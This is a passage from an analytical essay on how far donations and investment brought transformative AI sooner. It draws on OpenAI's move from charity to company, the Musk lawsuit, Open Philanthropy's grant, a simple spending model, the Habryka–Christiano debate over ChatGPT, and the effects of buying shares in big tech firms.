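Merton allowed for exceptional people. He noted that the physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists also made independently. Without Kelvin, the world would have had to wait for many other scientists, each of whom made only one or two of those discoveries. A donor who kept a researcher like Hinton in research for 30 years may therefore have saved more time than a count of separate inventions suggests.

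### When one delay causes another

Small delays can also add up. If each of five advances would have taken two years longer without a certain funder, and nobody could start on one until the previous one was finished, the last would have arrived ten years later. A supporter of donations can therefore accept that someone else would soon have made each discovery and still argue that donations had a large total effect.

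But the steps in AI did not form a single line. AlexNet needed a training method, a large collection of pictures and fast, programmable graphics chips, so its date depended on whichever came last:

earliest date = the latest of (method, data, chips)

Backpropagation was ready in 1986, suitable chips by about 2007 and ImageNet in 2009. On this simple model, a ten-year delay to backpropagation would not have delayed AlexNet, because backpropagation would still have been ready by 1996. A two-year delay to ImageNet would have made AlexNet two years late. Early steps could be delayed longer than late ones without affecting the result, and donors were most prominent in the early steps.

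The model is too simple because in it a method can go unused until computers are fast enough, with nothing lost. Between 1986 and 2012, researchers learned a great deal about how to make backpropagation work, and they taught this to students such as Sutskever. LeCun's postcode reader and the LSTM both depended on backpropagation. With ten years less practice, Hinton's group might not have been ready to use the chips and pictures when they arrived. Arora and colleagues found that companies gained more from trained scientists than from published papers, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

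A field that started late would also have run its first experiments on much faster computers, paid for by people who bought them for other reasons. Researchers could have tried in a week what had taken their predecessors months. A ten-year delay in 1986 might then have shrunk to two or three years by 2012, though nobody can measure this.

Delays add up regardless of which funder prevents them. If donors deserve credit for the later advances that followed from their grants, so do the navy, the German and Canadian research councils, and AT&T. Together, the public funders supported more of the steps.

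## What OpenAI's change from charity to company shows

Donations funded OpenAI for roughly its first three years, and investors have provided most of its money since, so its history comes closer than any other laboratory's to a test of the two kinds of funding. It is only one case, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the donors. But a lawsuit has made public many of the founders' private emails and notes, in which they discuss the choice between donors and investors in unusual detail.

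### A pledge of $1 billion

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), promised research free from any need to make a profit. Its funders, including Musk, Altman, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

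The size of the pledge was Musk's idea. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them in an email to announce far more "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever the others didn't give. OpenAI (2024) later published the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*.

Donors gave less than 14% of the pledge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts donations over the first four years at about $137 million, and TechStory, citing tax filings, gives $133.2 million up to 2021. OpenAI counts less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so his share was at most a third. Reports of his later trial put his donations at $38 million, which would be 28% of the total.

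OpenAI depended on Musk more at the start than these totals suggest. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes on a November 2017 conversation, in which Musk complains that he has supplied 70% of the cash so far and that people named on OpenAI's website have contributed nothing. If he had made nearly all his donations by then, the other donors had together given only $16–19 million in two years.

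The charity was much better at attracting researchers. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted, though he presumably chose people he thought would be interested. By January 2018 he was telling Musk that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay.

Sutskever came from Google, which would gladly have kept paying him. To the extent that OpenAI hired researchers like him, its donors moved researchers from one laboratory to another rather than adding any to the field. Their money brought transformative AI closer only if those researchers achieved more at OpenAI than they would have elsewhere.

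### "Billions per year"

Most of the emails below come from *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to release, so they are better evidence of what the founders thought about money than of who behaved well.

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that such ideas came from top people and that large computer clusters mattered less, a view that strongly favors pure research.

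By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Extra computers had once only let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time. That was not much of an advantage, so a university could compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to use hundreds of chips together to run an experiment 100 times larger without taking much longer. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete grew 10- to 100-fold.

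In July, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, then Google's main AI laboratory, had about 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Donors could have covered that, but he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that year. He thought AGI might ultimately require less than $10 billion of hardware.

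In his notes from November, however, Brockman thought OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". But Altman testified that after Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, they were running OpenAI "on a shoestring". According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a set of notes from the trial, OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million. Brockman may have meant only that money beyond the $150 million would have been wasted. Even so, the founders wanted billions mainly for experiments they expected to run later.

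In January 2018 Brockman reported to Musk on his talks with possible funders. He said he had found "appetite for donations" among people who believed AGI could arrive within ten years, and "very large appetite for investments" among the same people. People who believed in OpenAI would put in more if they got shares. Brockman's report is probably the most useful evidence in the correspondence, because it compares donations with investment for the same project and the same funders.

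Musk doubted that either would be enough. According to Brockman's notes, he said donors who saw a request for $10 billion would "run to the hills". The founders briefly considered raising that sum by selling digital tokens to the public. Musk proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, with an initial budget of $1 billion, but the staff didn't want to work there. He left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

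Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. So unless Altman was counting money that investors had already promised, the charity could have carried on at roughly its existing size when it turned to them. But the founders thought that it would then lose to Google. One reason, according to Fortune (2019), was that companies with their own cloud businesses didn't have to pay market rates for computing, whereas OpenAI did.

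### Investors take over

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Most of OpenAI's staff moved to the company, which had about 100 employees. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million, according to Fortune (2026).

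The first investors included a venture firm, Khosla Ventures, and Hoffman's charitable foundation. His Aphorism Foundation had been one of the main donors the year before, so the same foundation seems to have donated to OpenAI and then invested in it.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, about seven times the total donations. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called even this petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need. He was right, since Microsoft's investments reached $13 billion by 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

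Donors could probably have paid to train GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The Chronicle of Philanthropy gives the cost as $4.6 million, less than a tenth of what the nonprofit spent in 2018. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, and OpenAI trained the model on a cluster that Microsoft provided. But it suggests that a rich charity could still have built a leading model in 2020. By early 2025, training OpenAI's latest model cost more than $100 million, which would have used up most of what donors had ever given OpenAI. Microsoft had been funding OpenAI for over three years when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

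Investment since then has far exceeded the donations. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. By November it had raised another $15 billion, as Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports.

| Money | Sum | Compared with the donations |
|---|---|---|
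| Donations in the first four years | About $137 million | – |
| Microsoft's investments, 2019–2023 | $13 billion | 95 times |
| Funding round of March 2026 | $122 billion | 890 times |
| Funding round of November 2026 | $15 billion | 110 times |

Interfax-Ukraine also reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is more than Sutskever had expected all the hardware for AGI to cost. At that rate, the donations OpenAI received in its first four years would cover about 28 hours of losses.

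### What the charity owns now

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped profits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of 26%, then worth about $130 billion. It appoints the company's board and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

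At the end of 2025, the foundation valued its shares in OpenAI at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The total of $167 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Investors have since valued the company at $1.25 trillion. If only the two funding rounds of 2026 diluted the foundation's 26% stake, its shares would now be worth about $275 billion.

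By the end of 2025, each dollar donated to OpenAI had become about $1,200 of charitable wealth, held as shares. These are valuable because investors paid for the research and expect profits from it, so the growth doesn't measure how much the donations did for AI. They are also hard to spend, and the foundation made only about $41 million in grants in 2025.

The foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against AI's risks (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Little of this money seems likely to bring transformative AI closer.

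### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

One of OpenAI's largest donors wanted influence over the organization more than it wanted to fund research. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years, about a fifth of everything donors gave. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

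Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it wanted to be involved early. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for AI safety research, policy analysis and high-quality basic research.

However, OpenAI could spend the grant on anything, and most of its work at the time was on making AI more capable. The grant therefore helped pay for that work too, whatever Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving it. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, $10 million would cover about ten weeks.

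Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. These ties are a reason to be careful with Open Philanthropy's favourable view of OpenAI's leaders, but its prediction that OpenAI would be important has proved right.

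Karnofsky, who is hardly a neutral judge of the grant, defended it years later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that OpenAI had helped AI advance, and that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which he considers bad in itself. But he thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been harmful overall. He pointed out that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions, and he didn't count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

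In an online debate in 2023, one defender of the grant argued that the money mattered much less than the several effective altruists who had taken jobs at OpenAI. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. He guessed that staff with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, while the effect of the $30 million was tiny by comparison. He said his guess was higher than those of other people he had talked to, and that most of these staff would have worked at OpenAI without the grant.

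He gave no calculation, and the top of his range is hard to believe. A difference of three years would put the AI of 2023 roughly back at the level of 2020, when GPT-3 had just come out. As another participant suggested, the effect also depends on who would otherwise have had these jobs. If OpenAI had instead hired equally good researchers with different motives, the effect would be close to zero.

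Still, he may well be right about people and money. His view fits what Arora and colleagues found about trained scientists and published papers. People in the debate also discussed whether a 0.001% speed-up would be worth accepting in exchange for more safety work. Over 20 years, that would be a speed-up of less than two hours, and the $30 million surely sped up progress by more than that.

### Musk v. OpenAI

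Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, which means putting money given for a charitable purpose to another use. He also accused them of unjustly enriching themselves and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the for-profit structure undone and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any promise to its donors.

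Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). The judge expected him to struggle on appeal because whether he sued in time was a question of fact (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled. An appeal by Musk's company xAI concerns a separate case about trade secrets (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

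The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place, but donors still don't know whether they can stop a nonprofit laboratory from turning into a company. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts had no conditions attached, and the court never had to decide whether that was true. A donor who wants to prevent such a change should put conditions in writing.

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations ask how they can know she won't "pull an OpenAI". She turned down a venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million for her laboratory, over 30 times its yearly budget, if it gave up its charitable status.

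### Would investors have started OpenAI?

On one reading of this history, donors created an organisation that investors would not have started, and investors then paid to expand it. OpenAI's early results are the best evidence for this. In August 2017 its program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That year its researchers also worked with DeepMind on a method for training AI from people's judgements of its behaviour, which OpenAI later used for ChatGPT.

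OpenAI built the first GPT language model in 2018. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) points out that its larger successor, GPT-2, appeared a month before the capped-profit company and well before Microsoft's investment. GPT-3 was a much larger model of the same kind. Donors had therefore paid for most of the work that began this line of research, and investors arrived once it looked promising. If Microsoft would otherwise have spent its $13 billion on something unrelated to AI, the donations drew about 95 times their own value into AI. But Microsoft could have funded its own AI researchers or other AI companies instead, so the true figure is probably much lower.

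It isn't clear that OpenAI had to be a charity. In November 2015, before it launched, Musk wrote that the structure didn't seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Musk, the largest donor, would apparently have been happy to invest instead. Many of the other founding donors invested in start-ups for a living, and DeepMind and Vicarious, which had similar ambitions, had already raised money from investors.

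The first investors did not insist on quick revenue either. In 2019 OpenAI told them that it would work on new AI technology rather than products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI, and they still invested. But they could see GPT-2 by then, while investors in 2015 would have had only a list of names to go on. If OpenAI had begun as a company, it might also have found it harder to recruit researchers who distrusted companies, although it could have offered them shares.

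Somebody would probably have funded a similar laboratory within a few years, but perhaps not with the same people or the same interest in language models.

### Would Google have got there anyway?

The opposite reading is that donations were too small by the time of the decisive results, and that Google or another company would have produced similar systems anyway. Sutskever estimated that Google had about 170 times as many graphics chips as OpenAI in 2017. Google had also just invented the transformer. In October 2018, four months before GPT-2, it released BERT, a language model built on the transformer.

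In January 2018 Brockman listed for Musk ten major AI achievements of the previous five years. Six came from companies, three from people who were graduate students at the time, and only one, the Dota program, from OpenAI. Brockman was trying to persuade a donor of OpenAI's worth, so he had no reason to leave out any of its achievements. But OpenAI had existed for only two of those five years and had not yet developed its language models.

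Paul Allen's institute, Ai2, is a rough comparison for OpenAI. It began a year earlier with a similar mission and comparable funding, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, and it stayed a charity. It still publishes open models, but has increasingly turned to tools such as one for detecting illegal fishing. Donations on this scale were evidently not enough to keep a laboratory at the frontier of AI, though Ai2's choice of projects may also reflect its leaders' different goals.

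The case for Google is weakened by the fact that OpenAI built GPT-3 first, even though Google had the chips, the transformer and the staff. Google needed somebody to decide that a very large language model was worth the expense. It announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't open it to the general public until after ChatGPT had succeeded. Google would very probably have reached the same point without OpenAI as a competitor, but it might well have taken a year or two longer.

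## How much sooner one more dollar brings transformative AI

"A year or two" is a guess about the effect of a whole organisation. A funder needs to know what a little more money would do on top of what others already spend. Nobody has measured this for AI, but a simple model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect and what it depends on.

### A simple model

Suppose transformative AI arrives once the world has spent a total of *R* dollars on it, and the total spent so far grows at a continuous rate *g*. If that total doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69, and if it triples, ln 3, or about 1.10. The model is only illustrative, since nobody knows *R* or whether any sum would be enough.

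If all spending rises by a fraction *f* and stays that much higher, the total reaches *R* sooner by

ln(1 + *f*)/*g* years.

Spending on leading models has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a lasting 2% rise in all spending brings transformative AI forward by about 7 days, and a lasting 5% rise by about 16 days. The gains are small because spending would soon have reached the higher level anyway. If spending grew by only 10% a year, the same 5% rise would bring transformative AI forward by about six months.

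A single extra sum *A* brings the date forward by about

*A*/(*gR*) years.

This is because *gR* is the field's annual rate of spending when transformative AI arrives, and an extra sum brings that date forward by the time the field would take to spend the same amount at that rate. If *R* is $3 trillion and spending doubles every year, the field is spending about $5.7 billion a day by the end, so one more dollar brings transformative AI forward by about 15 millionths of a second.

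| Extra sum, spent once | *R* = $3 trillion | *R* = $10 trillion | *R* = $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $137 million | 35 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| $10 billion | 1.8 days | 13 hours | 4 hours |
| $100 billion | 18 days | 5 days | 1.8 days |

The table assumes that spending doubles every year, which is close to what the largest technology firms are doing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald.

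Three trillion dollars is a fairly low threshold. The field would spend $1.5 trillion in the last year before reaching it. Bank of America already expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, although some of that will go on things other than AI (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). A higher threshold would make every sum in the table matter less.

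In the model, a donated dollar and an invested dollar have the same effect. If one does more in reality, the reason must be something the model leaves out, such as what the money buys or how other funders respond to it.

### What it would take to gain six months

Donors gave OpenAI roughly $137 million in its first four years. If that money simply added to total funding, it brought transformative AI forward by 35 minutes. If it instead drew in enough other money and talent to bring transformative AI forward by six months, its effect would be about 7,600 times larger.

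Gaining six months with money alone would take a lasting 41% rise in everyone's spending, or roughly $900 billion in total. (The formula for a single sum is accurate only when the sum is small compared with *R*.) Microsoft's $13 billion gained only 2.3 days, even if OpenAI's donors caused all of that investment and none of it would otherwise have gone into AI. OpenAI's two funding rounds of 2026 raised $137 billion, a thousand times the donations, and gained a little over three weeks on the same generous assumptions.

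So OpenAI's donors could have brought transformative AI six months closer only if they affected the whole industry, and not just by drawing money into OpenAI. If OpenAI's success caused every company to start its spending six months earlier, and spending then grew as it would have anyway, transformative AI would arrive six months earlier whatever *R* and *g* are.

Donors could also have paid for an idea that made transformative AI cheaper to reach. With spending doubling every year, an idea that cuts *R* by 29% brings transformative AI six months sooner, and one that halves *R* brings it a year sooner. The transformer may well have been that valuable, but Google paid for it.

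The idea also has to be one that companies would not have found in time with later funding. If a company would have found it two years later, but still before it was needed, the donor's discovery might bring transformative AI almost no sooner. By 2026 companies could afford to put hundreds of researchers on a problem that one donor-funded student might have worked on in 2016. The case for a donor is strongest when the donation leads to an idea that those researchers would not have thought to look for.

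### The argument about ChatGPT

In early 2023, Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano tried to quantify this kind of effect in a discussion on LessWrong, which Habryka runs. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable, because it had raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this estimate was unreasonably high.

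Christiano had helped develop a method of training AI from people's judgements, which OpenAI worked on as a charity and later used for ChatGPT. The dispute is therefore partly about what donor-funded research achieved. Habryka credited the method with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano replied that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that others would have had growing reason to develop the method anyway. He had an interest in the answer, since he considered speeding up AI a harm of his own work.

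A few weeks later, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and it soon began behaving erratically. Habryka took this as evidence for his view, because Microsoft seemed to have trained the chatbot without the method. Others suspected Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

Christiano asked how much was invested in AI altogether. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft. He thought that yearly investment varied by about 50%, and that products such as ChatGPT accounted for about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for only 8–20% of that amount to have added $10 billion of investment.

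Christiano pointed out a mistake in the reasoning that, if anything, helped Habryka. When many independent causes make investment vary, their variances add, but the sizes of their effects do not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². A cause with a $10 billion effect therefore accounts for only 1% of the variance.

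Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he was willing to accept a rise of 2–5% in total investment. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

Christiano's answer of one to two weeks is close to what the model gives for a lasting rise of 2–5% when spending triples every year. He didn't show a calculation, and he mentioned diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people, which the model doesn't include. His answer is therefore consistent with simple assumptions, but the agreement is not independent evidence for it.

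Habryka put the effect at 8–16 weeks. He thought much of the extra money would go directly into trying to build AGI, so he guessed that each extra dollar would do 3 to 5 times as much as the average dollar invested in AI. He had earlier guessed that a dollar spent on applications did only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. These guesses are compatible, because if half of the extra money went to AGI research, compared with 5% of AI investment in general, it would do 3.8 times as much per dollar.

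If a lasting 2–5% rise is treated as 3 to 5 times larger, transformative AI arrives about 3 to 11 weeks sooner in the model. Habryka also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to competition between companies, and that the first increase in investment would lead to more.

All these figures are personal estimates from a comment thread, and Habryka said he had "huge uncertainty" about the tenfold discount. He and Christiano disagree mainly about whether investment attracts more investment. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. In the model, moving $10 billion from 2025 to 2023 has no effect, because the total is the same by the end of 2025. The move would matter much only if the early money produced results that persuaded people to invest more.

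Investment has grown enormously since then. Another participant doubted that even four big technology companies could each invest $50 billion in 2023. He assumed they would spend two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, so each would need to hire about 55,000 people, when they employed only 100,000 to 200,000. He guessed that the major companies would invest something more like $50 billion together. In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest spenders spent $50 billion about every 22 days, and Amazon alone spent $75.8 billion in the quarter, according to Finance.ua. The companies spent the money mostly on chips and buildings and did not hire in proportion.

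This growth makes Habryka's idea of a race more plausible, but we can't tell from it how much of the race ChatGPT caused, because better models and growing revenue would have attracted investors too. The growth also makes $10 billion matter less, since that was 2–5% of Habryka's estimate for a year of AI investment but is about 1.4% of what four companies plan to spend in 2026.

### Diminishing returns and shortages

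In the model, each dollar buys the same amount of progress. If yearly progress were instead proportional to the square root of spending, four times the money would buy twice the progress, and a lasting 5% rise in spending would buy only about 2.5% more. But ordinary growth in spending would also buy less progress, and the two effects cancel out. The 5% rise would still bring transformative AI about 16 days sooner if spending triples each year.

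Diminishing returns do change the effect of a single sum. With them, an extra $10 billion spent just before transformative AI arrives brings it about 0.9 days sooner, instead of 1.8. Money spent when the field was small has a larger effect than in the basic model, because the best opportunities were still open.

Shortages further reduce the effect of sudden extra money. Chip makers can build factories for growth they expect, but they can't quickly meet an unexpected rise in orders. If every chip is already sold, a company with another billion dollars can get more chips only by outbidding someone else. That may speed up the company without speeding up the field as a whole, unless the company uses the chips better than the buyer it outbid.

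When supply is tight, some extra spending can go on higher prices instead of more chips. Anthropic recently paid much higher prices for computing power at short notice, and Microsoft cut its spending plan because capacity arrived late. Suppose a lasting 5% increase in spending buys only 2.5% more chips. If progress is limited by chips, the increase brings transformative AI 8 days sooner instead of 16. Higher prices also encourage suppliers to expand, so more of the money should eventually buy chips.

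Researchers are harder to produce than chips, and high salaries may only move them between laboratories. Donors who fund PhDs add researchers, though training takes several years and many of the graduates would have found other funding. If the supply of researchers is the main constraint, such gifts might have a far larger effect per dollar than one would estimate from either the model or the companies' spending.

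Some work also takes time regardless of money. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so a second laboratory can't run it early.

### What AGI researchers expected in 2009

In the AGI-09 survey, forecasts moved by only a few years when participants imagined that AGI research received $100 billion a year. AI Impacts reports that without the extra money, their median date for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to convince people in conversation that it is human, was 2040. Eleven of the 21 participants were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the rest worked for research organisations and technology firms.

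*How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the survey, gives the participants' reasons for expecting so little from the money. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, who didn't need vast funding. One said researchers would have to use each set of tools to build the next, which would take time regardless of funding.

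Several even thought the money would slow progress, because scholars would concentrate on fundraising and administration. Another feared that the money would eventually corrupt the field and suppress dissent. They also doubted that funders would choose well. Some pointed to the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government programme of the 1980s built around a single approach.

Several participants preferred giving modest grants to many groups trying different methods. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic version of the survey, likewise reports that participants were most sceptical about concentrating large sums on a few approaches. This resembles the argument for donations, since donors can easily afford many small grants.

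Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were probably sincere, because the doubters would have benefited most from the funding. That is a fair point, but many participants had unusual approaches of their own, and a huge programme might have funded their rivals. Goertzel himself thought a well-aimed $25 million could achieve a great deal.

The survey participants' doubts about large-scale funding look less convincing now. The four largest spenders spend $100 billion in about six weeks, and larger training runs have produced much more capable systems. But most of the money came after neural networks had started to work well, so this doesn't quite test the survey's question. If someone had spent $100 billion a year from 2009, much of it might have gone to methods that failed. The participants had no clear favourite, and the most popular specific method on the list was probability theory.

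### Shares and new capital

Most people who invest in an AI company buy shares from another investor, and the company gets none of their money. This is usually what happens when a saver buys Microsoft shares on the stock exchange. But a company that issues new shares, such as a start-up selling them to a venture fund, receives the payment and can spend it on research.

Buying existing shares can still help the company indirectly, by raising the share price. At a higher price, the company can issue fewer shares to raise the same sum, buy another company or pay its staff. But one buyer hardly moves the share price of a large company, and professional funds undo much of the effect by selling when the price rises above their own estimate of what the shares are worth.

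Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) estimate the size of the effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* by studying the opposite case, in which socially conscious investors sell shares in companies they consider harmful. Other investors will buy those shares only at a lower price, which raises the companies' *cost of capital*, the return they must offer investors. The size of the increase depends on how much money the sellers control, how much of the market they avoid, and how easily other investors will swap one group of shares for the other.

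Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock-market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The shares they avoid tend to rise and fall with the rest of the market, so other investors will hold more of them for only a slightly higher return. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that this raises the avoided companies' cost of capital by only 0.0044 percentage points. On a $1 billion data centre, that would add $44,000 a year to the return investors require. To have a significant effect, socially conscious investors would need to control more than 80% of the market.

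An earlier version of the estimate was 0.35 basis points. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports that even a very generous count of socially conscious investors raised it to only 8 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that joining or leaving the index that the largest social index fund follows had little effect on companies' share prices.

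These results probably apply to buying AI shares too, but less exactly. The calculation relies on investors seeing the two groups of shares as close substitutes. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy won't see supermarket shares as a good substitute for Nvidia shares, so buying AI shares might move prices more than estimated, though a single buyer's effect would still be tiny.

In *Analyzing divestment*, Christiano (2019) was more optimistic about selling shares, arguing that the first dollar divested is extremely cost-effective. Suppose 25 cautious investors each own 4 of a company's 100 shares. If one refuses to own any, the others must hold about 4.2 each, and they will want a slightly lower price for taking the extra risk. The investor who refuses loses almost nothing, because he can put his money into something else nearly as good. Someone who buys a few more AI shares than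 usual would have the opposite effect at a similarly low cost.

Critics replied that the cost rises quickly after the first dollar. One participant in a later discussion assumed that investors could cut a company's output by $10 for each dollar of returns they gave up. Even then, cutting the largest technology companies' output by 1% would cost about $10 billion. Christiano and his critics may both be right, since a tiny effect can be good value if it costs even less. But a tiny effect on share prices won't change the date of transformative AI much.

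Share prices may also affect companies that never need to raise money. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) points out that trading existing shares can change what a company does without changing how much capital it raises. Managers often own shares in their company, for instance, so they have a reason to raise the price. If investors reward spending on AI, managers may spend more on it, and a fall in the price may make them more careful.

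### Big technology firms start issuing shares

Zvi Mowshowitz advised against investing in AI companies, but in 2023 he made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. He thought buying their shares did little harm because they had essentially unlimited cash. This was reasonable at the time, but some of the largest companies now need outside money.

In June 2026 Alphabet increased a planned share sale to $84.75 billion (CNA, *Alphabet to raise $84.75 billion in upsized equity offering*). It hadn't offered stock for 20 years (Semafor, *Alphabet to sell $80 million in stock to fund AI buildout*, 2026; "million" in the headline is an error for "billion"). In October Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion. It had just reported its first negative *free cash flow* in over a decade, meaning its capital spending exceeded the cash from its business (The Straits Times, *Meta eyes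 record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*, 2026).

Finance.ua reports that Amazon's free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion in the third quarter, while Microsoft's was $18.6 billion. A share purchase that helps Amazon or Meta may therefore not change what Microsoft spends.

A company buying back its own shares presumably has more cash than it wants to invest, so extra money may go to its shareholders. Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In those months of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft put nearly all of the $498 billion their businesses brought in into capital spending. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over after capital spending. New capital is therefore more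 likely to turn into AI spending than it was in 2025.

Not all of the new money is for AI. About $30 billion of Alphabet's sale will cover taxes on the shares it gives its employees, according to ABC Money's *Alphabet Capital Raise Upsized to $84.75bn* (2026). Alphabet would otherwise have paid these taxes from its own cash, so the sale still leaves it with more to spend on data centres. Some of the money will also arrive later. Meta (2026) says it won't initially receive anything from its $22.5 billion offering of ordinary shares. Banks and other dealers sell the shares first, and Meta gets the money when it settles with them later.

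Alphabet planned to raise $40 billion, and Meta may raise up to $60 billion, through *at-the-market* programmes, in which a company gradually sells new shares on the stock exchange at the going price. Someone who buys Alphabet shares while such a programme is running can't tell whether their money goes to Alphabet as new capital or to another investor selling existing shares.

The share price also matters more to a company that is selling shares. Alphabet's shares fell by 13% at the end of October after its quarterly results, and after a fall of that size a company has to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same amount. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes investors losing patience with the AI spending. If enough of them sell, companies might have to cut back, but investors across much of the market would have to change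 their minds for that to happen.

Companies can also borrow. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. A company that can't sell shares at a good price may sell bonds instead, so even money paid directly to it may only replace money it would have borrowed.

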